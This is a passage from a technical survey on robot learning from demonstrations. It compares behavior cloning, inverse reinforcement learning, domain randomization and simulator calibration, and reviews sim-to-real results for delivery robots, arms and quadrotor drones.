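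The theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions, the reward may depend on the next state but is otherwise unrestricted, and the learner has unlimited data of a kind that, like demonstrations, reveals only average rewards. It establishes only which rewards exist. A learner that favors small or simple rewards would probably not assign 8 points to an overshoot, but that choice would come from its built-in preference rather than from the demonstrations. Even without the theorem, any reward for overshooting fits the data if the simulated robot never overshoots.

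Skalse and colleagues note that restricting the reward to states and actions removes this freedom. But the restriction assumes that an action's outcome doesn't affect the reward, which is false in the braking example.

Asking people to pick the better of two clips can help more. Skalse and colleagues also analyze these comparisons. Under a particular model of how people err, unlimited comparisons of clips of any length fully determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. A person who has never overshot the line can still judge a clip of an overshoot to be worse than one of a stop, but the simulator must be able to produce the overshoot.

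### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues take a stricter approach and let the reward depend only on the state the robot is in. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains two things in turn. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behavior from the current policy's, and the policy practices until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. The classifier's score has a fixed form:

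f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward the developer keeps. The function h absorbs the shaping, and the developer throws it away after training.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a state-only reward learned in one environment gives the right policy under any dynamics if three assumptions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state. The learned reward must reproduce the expert's optimal policy in the training environment. A chain of links must connect every pair of states, where two states are linked if the robot can reach both in one step from some common state.

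The braking example shows why the last assumption matters. A state-only reward gives separate values to stopping at the line, stopping short and being past the line. If no action in the simulator takes the robot past the line, that state isn't connected to the others, and the theorem doesn't cover its value. The learner can at least infer that being past the line is worse than stopping if people could drive past it but never do.

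The less often the brakes fail, the lower the learned value of an overshoot must be before a planner switches to early braking. With 30 percent overshoots, the planner switches once that value is below 0.33, so even a crude estimate is enough. With 3 percent overshoots, early braking is still better, at 0.8 against 0.67, but the planner switches only if the learned value is below about −5.7. A few hundred demonstrations in which nobody ever overshoots are unlikely to determine the value that well.

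Fu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged "ant." They learned a reward from an ant that ran forward, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy turned the ant around and crawled with the two remaining legs, scoring 130.3. A policy copied from the original ant by an imitation method called GAIL scored −58.8, and training on the true reward gave 315.5. The learned reward still led the altered ant to move forward, but with less than half the score achieved using the true reward. The state-only restriction also lowered the score on a running task called Half-Cheetah, where nothing changed between learning the reward and testing. The state-only version scored 891.9 there, compared with 1839.8 for the version that also used actions. All of these tests were in simulation, and the demonstrators were trained policies, not people.

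The ant was retrained with its damaged body. A robot with a learned reward likewise has to train on hardware or plan with a roughly accurate model of the real dynamics, because a policy frozen after simulation no longer uses the reward.

### Demonstrations under more than one set of dynamics

Developers can also narrow down the reward by watching people pursue the same goal under different conditions. If people brake late with strong brakes and early with weak ones, a reward that assigns fixed values to late and early braking can't explain both choices. The reward has to depend on what happens after braking.

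Earlier theory held that demonstrations from two environments are enough to infer a reward that transfers, provided the environments satisfy an algebraic condition, which nearly any difference between them will satisfy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this does not hold when the learner has finite data. In the paper's example, the expert wants to be in one of two states, and the learner recovers the opposite reward. Both training environments satisfy the condition, but in both the expert's actions barely affect the next state, so an expert with the opposite goal would behave almost identically. In a third environment, where actions do affect the next state, the reversed reward leads to the wrong state.

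They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ that measures how differently the two environments respond to actions. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then in any other environment the loss from using that reward is at most

ε = ε̂ / (c · sin²(θ/2))

where c depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound about four times worse. With demonstrations from a single environment, they can guarantee transfer only to similar dynamics. The constants are large, and under the most common model of human choice the bound grows exponentially with how far ahead the expert plans. In their test, on a small grid with wind, they used between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each expert. The theory is better evidence for varying the dynamics a lot than for any particular number of demonstrations.

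In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues had the learner choose the environments. Their method first goes through every available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In other environments, an extra error remains if the best policy there depends on some part of the reward that none of the available ones reveal. A developer therefore can't make up for a lack of demonstrations with bad brakes by collecting more with good brakes.

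One experiment compared several methods after 100 demonstrations, using 1,000 environments that none of the methods had seen. The training environments differed from one another either by similar amounts or by very unequal amounts. The numbers below are worst-case losses under the true reward, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

| What the robot learned | Similar differences | Unequal differences |
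|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, environments taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy imitating across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

The reward learned in one environment did worse than cloning in both columns, contrary to the common view that a learned reward transfers better than copied actions. In the first column, most of the improvement seems to come from seeing several environments, because a policy that only imitates also improves a great deal when it sees them. In the second column, that policy has no such advantage, and the actively learned reward is clearly best. Skipping the first pass through the environments gave slightly better results still (2.86 and 12.63).

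The environments had 20 states and 5 actions, the reward was a simple weighted sum, and the demonstrators were computed policies, so there is little reason to expect the same ratios on a sidewalk. The method's choice of demonstrations may still be useful in practice. In a maze task, it often selected mazes where the goals were out of reach, because the expert's wandering showed that no other place was worth going to. A developer could similarly block every route to the door and see what people do with the robot.

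### Working out the reason behind a demonstration

A learned reward has to work with different dynamics and also with objects on a real street or table that no demonstration included. If someone steers a robot's coffee cup around a laptop, the robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person wanted it to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, March 2026) uses a language model to find the more general reason behind demonstrations. The model receives demonstrations and ordinary motions in the same scenes, such as the shortest path, and writes a sentence explaining the difference. When new objects appear, it uses this sentence to match each one to a training object with the same role or mark it as irrelevant. The learned reward then scores the scene as if it contained the matched training objects. For example, if the demonstrations show how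 to pack a paintbrush and the model infers the intent "pack art supplies," it matches modeling clay, but not a toothbrush, to the paintbrush.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, measuring how often the reward was higher for the better of two motions. The method beat the next-best one by about 20 percent on the two harder tasks and 7 percent on the two easier ones. On a real arm, the reward also favored the right objects among small sets of candidate motions. The system received the objects as text labels, so these tests don't cover recognition errors.

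In GIFT, a language model infers the demonstrator's intent, which the demonstrator never states. The inference is sometimes too broad or too narrow, and the system doesn't yet abstain when its uncertainty is high. The inferred intent is a readable sentence, so a developer could ask the demonstrators whether it matches what they meant. This check would take little effort and would fit well with the list of constraints written before training. But GIFT would not help with late braking, which would still score 1, because GIFT changes which objects the reward applies to and not the reward itself.

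### What speaks for each choice

Cloning is the better default if all the demonstrations come from one simulator with one set of dynamics. The results of Villin and colleagues suggest this, and the theory gives no reason to expect better from a reward learned under those conditions. Cloning also preserves the manner of a movement, such as slowing down gradually beside a child, which is difficult to express as a score. It avoids the risks that training will exploit a learned reward or that a new camera will make the reward inaccurate. The developer's main task is to make the simulator match the robot in the respects that affected the demonstrators' choices, and DAgger helps with the drift that remains.

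Inferring a reward is worth the extra work if the dynamics will keep changing, for instance because the robots carry different loads or drive on wet pavement, since people then don't have to demonstrate everything again for each condition. This requires demonstrations under clearly different dynamics, a simulator in which the important failures can happen, and a way to plan or practice under the new conditions. With a reward, unlike with a cloned policy, the developer can also compare the value assigned to an overshoot with the value people say it has.

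Engineers know that overshooting into a crossing is bad, so they can write that penalty by hand and infer only the parts of the reward they can't specify. Clearance from pedestrians is a good candidate for a state-only reward because it is the distance between the robot and a person, regardless of how the wheels moved to get there. The moment to start braking is a poor candidate for copying because it depends heavily on the brakes.

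If the choice is still unclear, a small trial can help. The developer sets aside one simulated condition, such as brakes at 70 percent strength, and has a few people demonstrate in it. The developer then runs the cloned policy there unchanged, along with a policy that uses the learned reward to plan for the weaker brakes. The policy that comes closer to what those people did, in both success and meeting the written constraints, is the better candidate for the real robot.

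## Setting up domain randomization and calibrating the simulator

The policy learns in a simulator whose brakes, cameras and floors differ from the real ones, whether the developer copies actions or infers a reward. The two main remedies are *calibration* and *domain randomization*, and most projects use both. Calibration, or system identification, means adjusting the simulator until it reproduces measurements of the real robot. Domain randomization means varying the simulator during training, in the hope that a policy that works in many simulated worlds will also work in the real one. Researchers developed these methods to preserve skill. Their effect on the robot's goals is more mixed, because a policy can cope with uncertain physics by giving up something the demonstrators wanted.

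### The objective and the procedure

Let ξ stand for all the simulator settings that might be wrong, such as mass, friction and delay. The developer chooses a probability distribution p(ξ) over them, and training looks for the policy π with the highest average reward:

max_π E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ E_{τ∼π,ξ} [ R(τ) ] ]

R(τ) is the total reward in one run τ. The inner average is over runs in one version of the simulator, and the outer average is over versions. Behavior cloning has no reward to maximize, so it instead minimizes the average imitation error over demonstrations from different versions.

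Randomizing appearance means changing textures, lighting or camera position. The right action usually stays the same, since a robot should stop for a pedestrian whatever the color of the pavement, so software can re-render old demonstrations. Randomizing dynamics means changing friction, mass, motor strength or delay. This often changes the right action, since a robot with weaker brakes has to brake earlier, so the developer needs new demonstrations or a reward that still holds under the new dynamics. Randomizing appearance can also erase a signal people relied on. If every floor marking gets a random color, the policy learns to ignore the color of the yellow tape that demonstrators stayed behind.

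Researchers have added noise to simulated sensors and motors since at least 1995. In 2017, Sadeghi and Levine's CAD2RL flew a real quadrotor drone from camera images after training only in simulated scenes with random textures. The same year, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), the detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters. Peng and colleagues extended randomization to dynamics in 2018, with a real arm that pushed a puck to a target. OpenAI then automated the method for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube, widening the randomization ranges as the policy improved.

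A developer today would typically go through these steps:

1. List the settings that could differ on the real robot and affect either the task or a written constraint. Delay, motor response and payload nearly always belong on the list.
2. Measure whatever a scale, a test stand or a short recorded motion can determine.
3. Give each measured setting a range that covers measurement error and wear. Give settings that vary in use, such as floor friction, the range the robot will meet.
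4. Train, then check the written constraints at both ends of each range as well as in the middle.
5. Run the policy on hardware, and replay the same commands in the simulator.
6. Where the two disagree, correct the simulator or the ranges and train again.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A policy trained on a few versions of the simulator will exploit their particular errors, so its simulated score is too optimistic. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. Let J(π) be a policy's average return over the whole distribution, and Ĵₙ(π) its average over n randomly drawn simulators. The bias is

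bₙ = E[ max_π Ĵₙ(π) ] − max_π J(π) ≥ 0

The difference between the average score of each draw's best policy and max J(π) can't be negative. On any draw, the best policy for that draw scores at least as well as the policy that is best overall, whose score averages to max J(π) over many draws.

In their illustration, a person in a catapult is on either Mars or Venus, doesn't know which, and wants to set the spring so that the flight is as low as possible. With 30 random draws of the planet, the best height the optimizer found was on average about 0.9 meters lower than the best height actually achievable.

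Nobody can compute the bias directly in a real task, so Muratore and colleagues estimate a related gap. They train a candidate policy on one set of simulators, train reference policies on fresh sets, and measure how much better each reference does than the candidate on the reference's own set. If the gap could plausibly exceed a chosen threshold, they start again with more simulators. They tested the resulting policies on a real plate that balances a ball and a real cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on a single standard simulator solved both tasks in simulation but failed in 38 of 40 real runs with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies trained with randomization transferred in most cases.

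Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the real system lies inside the randomized range. If a real robot's motor is weaker than any simulated motor in that range, drawing more simulators from the same range does not make the estimate more reliable for that robot.

### Ranges that are too wide

Suppose a delivery vehicle has to be able to stop within d = 10 meters. With friction coefficient μ and g = 9.81 m/s², its braking distance from speed v is v²/(2μg), so its highest safe speed is

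v = √(2μgd)

This is 13.3 meters per second at a friction of 0.9, about that of dry pavement, and 7.7 at 0.3. Suppose the demonstrators drove at 13.3 on dry pavement. If training varies friction from 0.3 to 0.9, never allows an overshoot and gives the policy no way to sense friction, the policy has to drive at 7.7 everywhere, which is 42 percent slower than the demonstrators on dry pavement. It never crashes, so it would pass a test that counted only safe arrivals, but it no longer drives at the speed the demonstrators chose and may have cared about.

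The objective above is an average, so it doesn't forbid overshooting unless the penalty is large enough. Let each meter per second be worth one point, let an overshoot cost C points, and let every friction value between 0.3 and 0.9 be equally likely. Between the two safe speeds, the expected score is

v − C · (v²/196.2 − 0.3)/0.6

and the best speed is about 58.9/C. With C = 6 the policy drives at 9.8 meters per second and overshoots on 32 percent of the simulated roads. With C at 7.7 or more it slows to 7.7 and never overshoots. The robot's speed therefore depends on a penalty and a friction range that an engineer chose, possibly without looking at how fast people drove.

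Cloning fails in a different way. Suppose the demonstrators can see that a road is slippery but the robot's sensors can't detect this. Half the recordings are at 13.3 meters per second, on dry pavement, and half are at 7.7, on slippery pavement. A policy that minimizes squared error will drive at the average, 10.5 meters per second, on both. This is slower than the demonstrators drive on dry pavement, and on the slippery road the robot needs 18.7 meters to stop.

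Measuring friction reduces the conflict: if the developer knows that it stays between 0.7 and 0.9 on the route, the safe speed rises to 11.7. The developer can also give the policy a friction estimate as an input, so that it can drive at 13.3 on dry roads and 7.7 on slippery ones, as long as the estimate is right. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) examines such policies and notes that too much randomization of camera position can hinder transfer.

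Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, saw excessive caution in a simulated arm that had to open a drawer. When they varied only the cabinet's sideways position, the arm learned to open the drawer with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, but with 10 centimeters it only reached the handle. Training lasted just 200 iterations, so more might have helped. Most of the reward came from reaching the handle, so the two reward curves were fairly close, and a developer who watched only the reward could have missed the failure. In another task, putting a peg that hung from a rope into a hole, wide randomization ranges produced pegs too large for the hole and ropes too short to reach it, so no policy could have solved those versions of the task.

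### Cues that never vary

Domain randomization removes a policy's reliance only on features that the simulator varies. Two policies that behave identically in every simulated version of the world get the same score, even if they would behave very differently on a real street.

This applies to the delivery robot that learned to follow the curb because its simulated pedestrians never walked there. The developer can vary the pavement, light, friction and payload in many combinations without making training favor the intended rule over following the curb. A real street where people walk along the curb is outside the simulated range, so the assumption behind the estimate by Muratore and colleagues fails here too.

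The developer has to vary where people walk independently of where the curb is, and a few exceptions may not be enough. If pedestrians are on the building side in 99 percent of encounters, the curb rule gives the right path in nearly all of them, so training does little to correct it. When searching the demonstration set for accidental rules, the developer should therefore also record how often each one agrees with the intended rule. Common accidental rules rely on the side of the street, the color of the target object, or the position of a drawer when the demonstrations always use the top one.

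This is also the main reason not to treat a wide set of randomization ranges as evidence that the policy has learned the correct aim. Varying forty physical settings gives good evidence about robustness to those forty, but none about a setting that stayed the same.

### Fitting the simulator to the real robot

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, describe a detailed calibration procedure for quadrotors. They weighed the drone, measured its arms and computed its moment of inertia from a digital model, with an estimated error within 10 percent. On a motor test stand, they swept the throttle from 0 to 100 percent to relate rotor speed to thrust, then switched it between 5 and 95 percent to measure the motor's response time constant, which was 35 milliseconds.

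They then matched the *step response*. They commanded the same sudden change in turning rate on the real and simulated drones, then adjusted the simulated delay and controller settings until the two response curves agreed in size and timing. The communication delay was about 90 milliseconds when a ground computer ran the policy and under 30 when the drone's onboard computer ran it. The drones act 30 times a second, so the simulator delays each command by three steps in the first case and two in the second. Omitting these delays from the simulator can cause rapid oscillation or a crash.

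After this work, Sun and colleagues didn't randomize the drone's physical parameters. They varied starting positions, gates and obstacles, and added noise to the simulated depth images for the vision tasks. The policies flew on the real drones without further training, and the simulated and real response curves were close.

Arms and legged robots need their own test motions for calibration. In *AdaDexTrack* (2026), researchers moved each joint of a robot arm and hand in sine waves, then fitted the simulated stiffness and damping to the recorded motion. They still randomized the dynamics afterwards, with wider ranges for the objects the hand would hold.

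On a walking robot, contact with the ground makes it hard to isolate one joint. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, recorded short walks and searched for the mass, balance and motor settings that best reproduced them. Their motor model is

τ_motor = κ · tanh(τ/κ)

Here τ is the torque the controller requests and κ is the level at which the motor saturates. If κ is 20 newton-meters, the motor delivers 4.9 when the controller requests 5, but only 19.3 when it requests 40. The researchers used the first fit to compute which walking commands would reveal most about the parameters, ran those commands on the robot, and fitted the parameters again. Policies trained in the resulting simulator did 42 to 63 percent better than the baselines on several movement tasks, including jumps by a four-legged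 robot carrying about a third of its own weight.

Chebotar and colleagues calibrate the whole distribution p(ξ) instead of a single set of values. They train a policy, run it three times on the real robot, and run it in thousands of simulated versions. They then shift p(ξ) toward the versions whose recordings best match the real ones, limiting the size of each shift, and train again. After two rounds, a real arm swung a peg into a hole in 18 of 20 trials. Another arm opened a drawer in all 20 trials after one round. Before that round, one finger had pushed too hard on the handle and forced the gripper open. The method needs a record of positions from the real robot but no reward.

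A simulator can fit the data well even when its fitted values are wrong. Chebotar and colleagues found that more damping could compensate for an error in a joint's compliance. Mass and braking force can compensate for each other in the same way. Suppose a delivery robot has a mass of 30 kilograms and a braking force of 90 newtons, so it decelerates at 3 m/s². A simulator with 60 kilograms and 180 newtons matches every recorded stop. With a 30-kilogram load, the real robot decelerates at 1.5 m/s² and needs 1.33 meters to stop from 2 meters per second, while the simulator predicts 2 m/s² and 1 meter. Weighing the robot or recording a few stops with a load would have prevented the error.

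Calibration also checks whether the simulated robot matches the real one, but not whether either does what people wanted. If a policy opens the wrong drawer both in the simulator and on the real cabinet, the recordings match and the fit looks excellent.

### When to measure and when to randomize

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared calibration with domain randomization on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with a hidden mass and length stood in for the real system. Scores were negative, with values nearer zero being better. Policies trained at the engineers' initial guess, without any measurements, scored −771. Ten measurement runs raised this to −344, and fifty to −337. Policies trained without measurements over a wide range that included the true values scored only −749. When measurements were available, varying the parameters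 by 50 percent around the estimate made the score 165 to 198 points worse.

The test strongly favored measurement because only two parameters were unknown and the simulator used exactly the right equations. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful on real robots, which have gear play, odd friction and other effects that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. Even with their pendulum, randomizing over a wide range helped when the initial guess was very far off and there were no measurements. They also cite navigation research in which a less faithful simulator transferred better.

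Work on legged robots suggests a similar order. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a 2018 project with a four-legged robot in which randomizing the dynamics wasn't enough. The researchers first had to improve the motor model, and then randomized what was still uncertain.

Molchanov, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*, tested several amounts of randomization on three real quadrotors. They trained networks to hover using the smallest drone's parameters, then had each network fly a figure eight. The table gives the average distance, in meters, from the intended path.

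| Training | 33 g drone | 73 g drone | 124 g drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ±10% | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| ±20% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| ±30% | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Full range of drones | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Hand-tuned controller | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Randomization did not reduce the error on the drone whose parameters the researchers already knew, but it reduced the error by about 30 percent on the largest drone, which differed most from the simulator. The smallest drone's poor result with 10 percent randomization is hard to explain by the range. It may reflect chance differences between training runs, since each row comes from one network chosen out of five. Molchanov and colleagues call the benefit moderate.

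Together, these results favor measuring the robot and randomizing only what remains uncertain or actually varies. This also helps the policy follow the demonstrators' intent, because a narrower range of randomization makes it less likely to drive more slowly than they did.

### What the policy commands

A developer can also reduce the damage from wrong dynamics by choosing what the policy outputs. A quadrotor policy can set each rotor's thrust, or it can set the total thrust and the *body rates*, the speeds at which the drone should turn about its three axes. In the second case, a conventional controller on the drone reads the gyroscope and adjusts the rotors until the drone turns at those rates. A policy can also output only a velocity and leave the rest to conventional software.

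In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) trained all three kinds. In the first simulated race, the simulator matched the training model exactly. The second race had more realistic aerodynamics and a 20-millisecond delay, and its policies were trained with randomization, which included varying the mass by up to 30 percent in either direction. The errors are average distances from the intended path in centimeters.

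| Policy output | Exact model | Changed model | Real race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust of each rotor | 9.2 | crash | not flown |
| Total thrust and body rates | 12.3 | 14.9 | 53.0 |
| Velocity | 197.9 | 176.7 | 200.8 |

Policies that controlled each rotor performed best with a perfect model but were unusable with an imperfect one. Kaufmann and colleagues couldn't fly them on the real drone because of its 60-millisecond delay. Policies that commanded velocity transferred with little change, but they were consistently about two meters off course, so they weren't much use for racing. Commanding body rates gave the best compromise, although a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the drone had an error of only 20 centimeters in the real race.

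Gronauer, Kissel and colleagues (2022), in *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors*, found the same sensitivity in 243 real flights of a 28-gram drone. Fitting the simulator to about an hour of flight data gave a delay of about 18 milliseconds and a motor time constant of roughly 0.1 seconds. They then trained policies with several right and wrong values for both. Policies that commanded the motors directly flew well only when the values were nearly right. Policies that commanded body rates tolerated larger errors, but a higher level of command isn't always safer. Policies that commanded tilt angles did worst, possibly because they acted only 25 times a second.

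All these drones learned from written rewards, so the results concern skill. When a robot learns from people, the command level already matters during recording, because each demonstration stores actions in the form that the policy will output. If demonstrators steer a simulated delivery robot by setting its speed and turning rate, a wheel controller on the real robot can add power when the parcel is heavy and still reach the speed they chose. If the demonstrations record motor currents instead, a policy that copies them perfectly will still move a heavily loaded robot more slowly and stop it later.

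## What happened when such policies flew

Learned policies have flown real drones through loops, dense forests and race courses, often after training only in simulation, but few of them learned from people. Eschmann and Loianno note in *HyperDrone* (2026) that imitation of human demonstrations is now a dominant method for robot arms and legged robots but is less common for aircraft. Drone researchers more often train a policy to copy a software planner that has information the real drone won't have. This limits what the flights can show about whether policies follow human intent, because a planner has no unstated wishes for a policy to follow.

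### Pilots as demonstrators

The best-known human demonstrations in this field come from Stanford, where Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng recorded an expert pilot's stunts with a model helicopter. They fitted a simulator to flight data and used it to compute controllers that repeated the stunts on the real machine. The pilot flew the real helicopter, so the demonstrations did not have to transfer from simulation. According to *Deep Drone Acrobatics* (Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues, 2020), the work also assumed near-perfect knowledge of the helicopter's position and motion, which in practice requires dedicated sensors around the flying area.

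The Stanford group tried to estimate the flight the pilot intended. No pilot flies the same loop twice, so they treated several attempts as noisy copies of one intended flight. This method reduces errors that vary between attempts but keeps consistent habits, whether or not the pilot meant them. For example, if nine loops each stray by about a meter in independent random directions, their average is off by only about a third of a meter once software has aligned them in time. But if the pilot drifts a meter to the left in all nine, the average does too, and the controller will copy the drift.

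Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, had four people land a quadrotor in the AirSim simulator, on a small pad on top of a vehicle. In one condition, the participants only demonstrated landings. In another, they demonstrated half the time and then supervised the policy, holding a trigger to take over whenever it did something they didn't want. After 20 episodes, the policies landed successfully 76.25 percent of the time with demonstrations alone and 90.25 percent with the combination, which also used 38 percent less human data.

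A takeover shows when a person found the policy's behavior unacceptable, which a demonstration can't show. The training software stored only the person's corrections, as extra observation-action pairs. A developer could also save the few seconds before each takeover and search them for constraints that nobody wrote down.

A landing counted as a success if the drone came down within 0.5 meters of the pad's center, at any speed. A drone that slammed into the pad would pass, although the people at the joystick presumably tried to land gently.

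*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) describes a separate experiment with 100 human landings, which took 28 minutes to record. A policy trained on them with the imitation method GAIL passed the pilot's average score after about 100 rounds of training and matched the pilot's best after about 400. However, the score came from a written task reward, so beating the pilot on it doesn't mean the policy flew the way the pilot wanted.

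A later experiment in the same dissertation added gusts of wind and combined five human demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on the final distance r from the center of the pad:

R = 1/(1 + r²)

Here, too, the reward did not depend on the approach or the touchdown speed. Only an imitation term in the training objective favored flying like the pilot. That term also stabilized training in a simulated lunar lander, where removing it lowered the average reward over three training runs from 262 to −106.

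None of these landing policies flew on a real drone. Goecks and colleagues describe hardware tests as future work, and two years later the dissertation still describes physical systems as an aim. In the 2018 paper, Goecks and colleagues predict that the method should work on real drones "in effectively the same manner", but they tested it only in simulation, where people taught a drone to land in about half an hour.

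### Drones that follow instructions

The main recent exceptions to the pattern that Eschmann and Loianno describe are drones that follow written instructions. For *UAV-Flow++*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 30,000 real flights in which certified pilots, each with over 800 hours of experience, carried out instructions such as orbiting a car. The pilots saw only the drone's camera view, so the recordings would not include reactions to things the policy could not detect. Annotators removed clips with unsafe or ambiguous flying, a stricter filter than checking whether the task succeeded. In the simulator, people carried out the complex instructions and scripts performed the fixed maneuvers.

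The policy first imitated 9,766 of the real flights and 10,109 simulated ones, then practiced four tasks in the simulator by reinforcement learning. The reward scored both the maneuver and the final position. For example, a drone told to pass an object had to fly past it and stop in the right place. Scoring both catches some failures in which the policy pursues the wrong aim, which a check for arrival alone would miss.

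The table compares the policy before and after practice. Path similarity is exp(−D/L), which equals 1 for identical paths. D measures how far the flight deviates from a reference flight after software aligns the two in time, and L is the reference flight's length.

| Simulated task | Success before | Success after | Path similarity before | Path similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an object | 55.0% | 90.8% | 0.394 | 0.335 |
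| Rotate | 24.4% | 100% | 0.334 | 0.660 |
| Land | 74.7% | 96.9% | 0.305 | 0.274 |
| Approach an object | 57.9% | 90.5% | 0.355 | 0.314 |

On three of the four tasks, the policy succeeded more often but its flights became less like the reference. The changes in similarity are small, and there are many good ways to approach a car, so this doesn't show that the policy lost anything the pilots cared about. But if the pilots kept well away from bystanders on the way to the car, the policy could lose that habit, because the task score wouldn't reward it. Only a penalty for departing from the earlier, imitation-trained policy would help preserve it.

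Yang and colleagues also flew the policy on a real drone, indoors and outdoors. The model ran on a ground computer, and part of each plan was out of date when it reached the drone, so the software skipped the waypoints for the time that had passed. With five waypoints a second and a delay of 0.6 seconds, for instance, it would skip three. Yang and colleagues present these flights as examples, not as a counted series of trials. The policy had also trained on thousands of real flights, so we can't infer from its performance how much it learned from the simulated ones.

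*WorldVLN* (2026) tested transfer more directly. Its model was trained only on simulator data and then followed instructions on a real quadrotor without further training, although the evidence is two representative flights. *Exp2VLA* (2026) sent a real drone to colored objects such as a green cone but kept the simulator in the loop, so it is weaker evidence about real camera images. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) trained its model on simulated data and tested it in 300 real trials at 10 sites, 8 of them absent from the training data. A human observer judged each outcome against set criteria.

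These drones are useful for studying intent because an instruction leaves room for a drone to fly well and still do the wrong thing. It can fly smoothly to the wrong car, or reach the right one by flying just above someone's head. An observer can see both failures, but the results will include them only if the scoring form has a place to record them.

### Copying a planner that knows more

Kaufmann and colleagues trained a drone to fly acrobatics without human demonstrations. Engineers wrote each maneuver as a path. For a power loop, the drone accelerates to 4.5 meters per second and flies a vertical circle with a radius of 1.5 meters. In simulation, a planner with exact knowledge of the drone's position and motion followed the path. A neural network then learned to copy the planner's commands using only the written path, a camera and motion sensors.

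The network learned through a version of DAgger in which the planner supplied the labels and took over whenever the network's command differed too much from its own. Training used only 150 simulated flights. Issuing random commands 30 percent of the time made the drone visit more varied states.

The transfer method was *abstraction*, which means replacing raw sensor data with something that differs less between the simulator and the real world. Instead of images, the network received *feature tracks*, the movements of distinctive points such as corners from one camera frame to the next. In a simulated test, a network trained on raw images completed 80 percent of its flips in the training scene and none against new backgrounds, while the network with feature tracks completed every flip in both settings. The researchers randomized sensor bias and the thrust-to-weight ratio by up to 10 percent,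 but left the appearance of the scene unchanged.

The policies completed all 10 attempts at each of the power loop, the barrel roll and the Matty flip (a backward loop that starts with a half turn) on a real quadrotor without further training, with accelerations of up to 3g. A run counted if the drone performed the maneuver correctly and the safety pilot didn't have to intervene. Thirty runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent, but they are strong evidence of skill on maneuvers that challenge expert pilots.

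Kaufmann and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for abstraction. If J is the cost of straying from the written path, then

J_real − J_sim ≤ C · K · D

D is the average distance between real and simulated sensor readings, K limits how sharply the policy's commands can change with its inputs, and C is a constant that depends on how smooth the actions are. The bound ignores differences in how the motors respond. Abstraction reduces D, and the paper concludes that abstraction also reduces the performance gap. But a smaller D lowers only the upper limit on the gap, so the experiments are the better evidence.

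J is the important term for intent. It measures distance from a path that engineers wrote, so even a gap of zero would not show whether the policy meets wishes the path leaves out. The policy also receives the path as an input throughout the flight. Because its aim is specified in such detail, the policy can hardly pursue a different one, and nearly every failure will come from a lack of skill.

*Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (Scaramuzza and Kaufmann, 2023) describes the same approach with more freedom of movement. The drone learned in simulation to copy a planner with privileged information, using depth images computed from two cameras. The simulator added realistic noise to these images. The drone then flew at 10 meters per second through forests, snow-covered terrain, derailed trains and collapsed buildings. It needed no further training, although these places were unlike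 any it had trained in. The overview doesn't give success rates.

Depth images transfer well because they record how far away things are and leave out most of their appearance. A drone policy that receives only depth can avoid a person as it avoids a tree, but it will struggle to give the person more room if the two have similar shapes, even if the human demonstrators did so.

*PILOT* (2026) still uses this approach, copying a privileged planner using a simulated depth camera, for both quadrotors and fixed-wing aircraft. The fixed-wing planner has a larger collision penalty because the aircraft is less agile. This is sensible, but it means that an engineer sets how cautious the policy becomes by choosing a number, with no pilot's behavior to check it against.

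### Flying without demonstrations

In 2023, Scaramuzza and Kaufmann wrote that their methods still fell short of professional pilots. That same year, Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its policy learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator that the researchers had corrected with data from real flights. Racing suits this method because the rules state nearly everything people want, which is to pass the gates in order as fast as possible. The result is excellent evidence that skill transfers, but it doesn't show whether a policy picks up unstated wishes.

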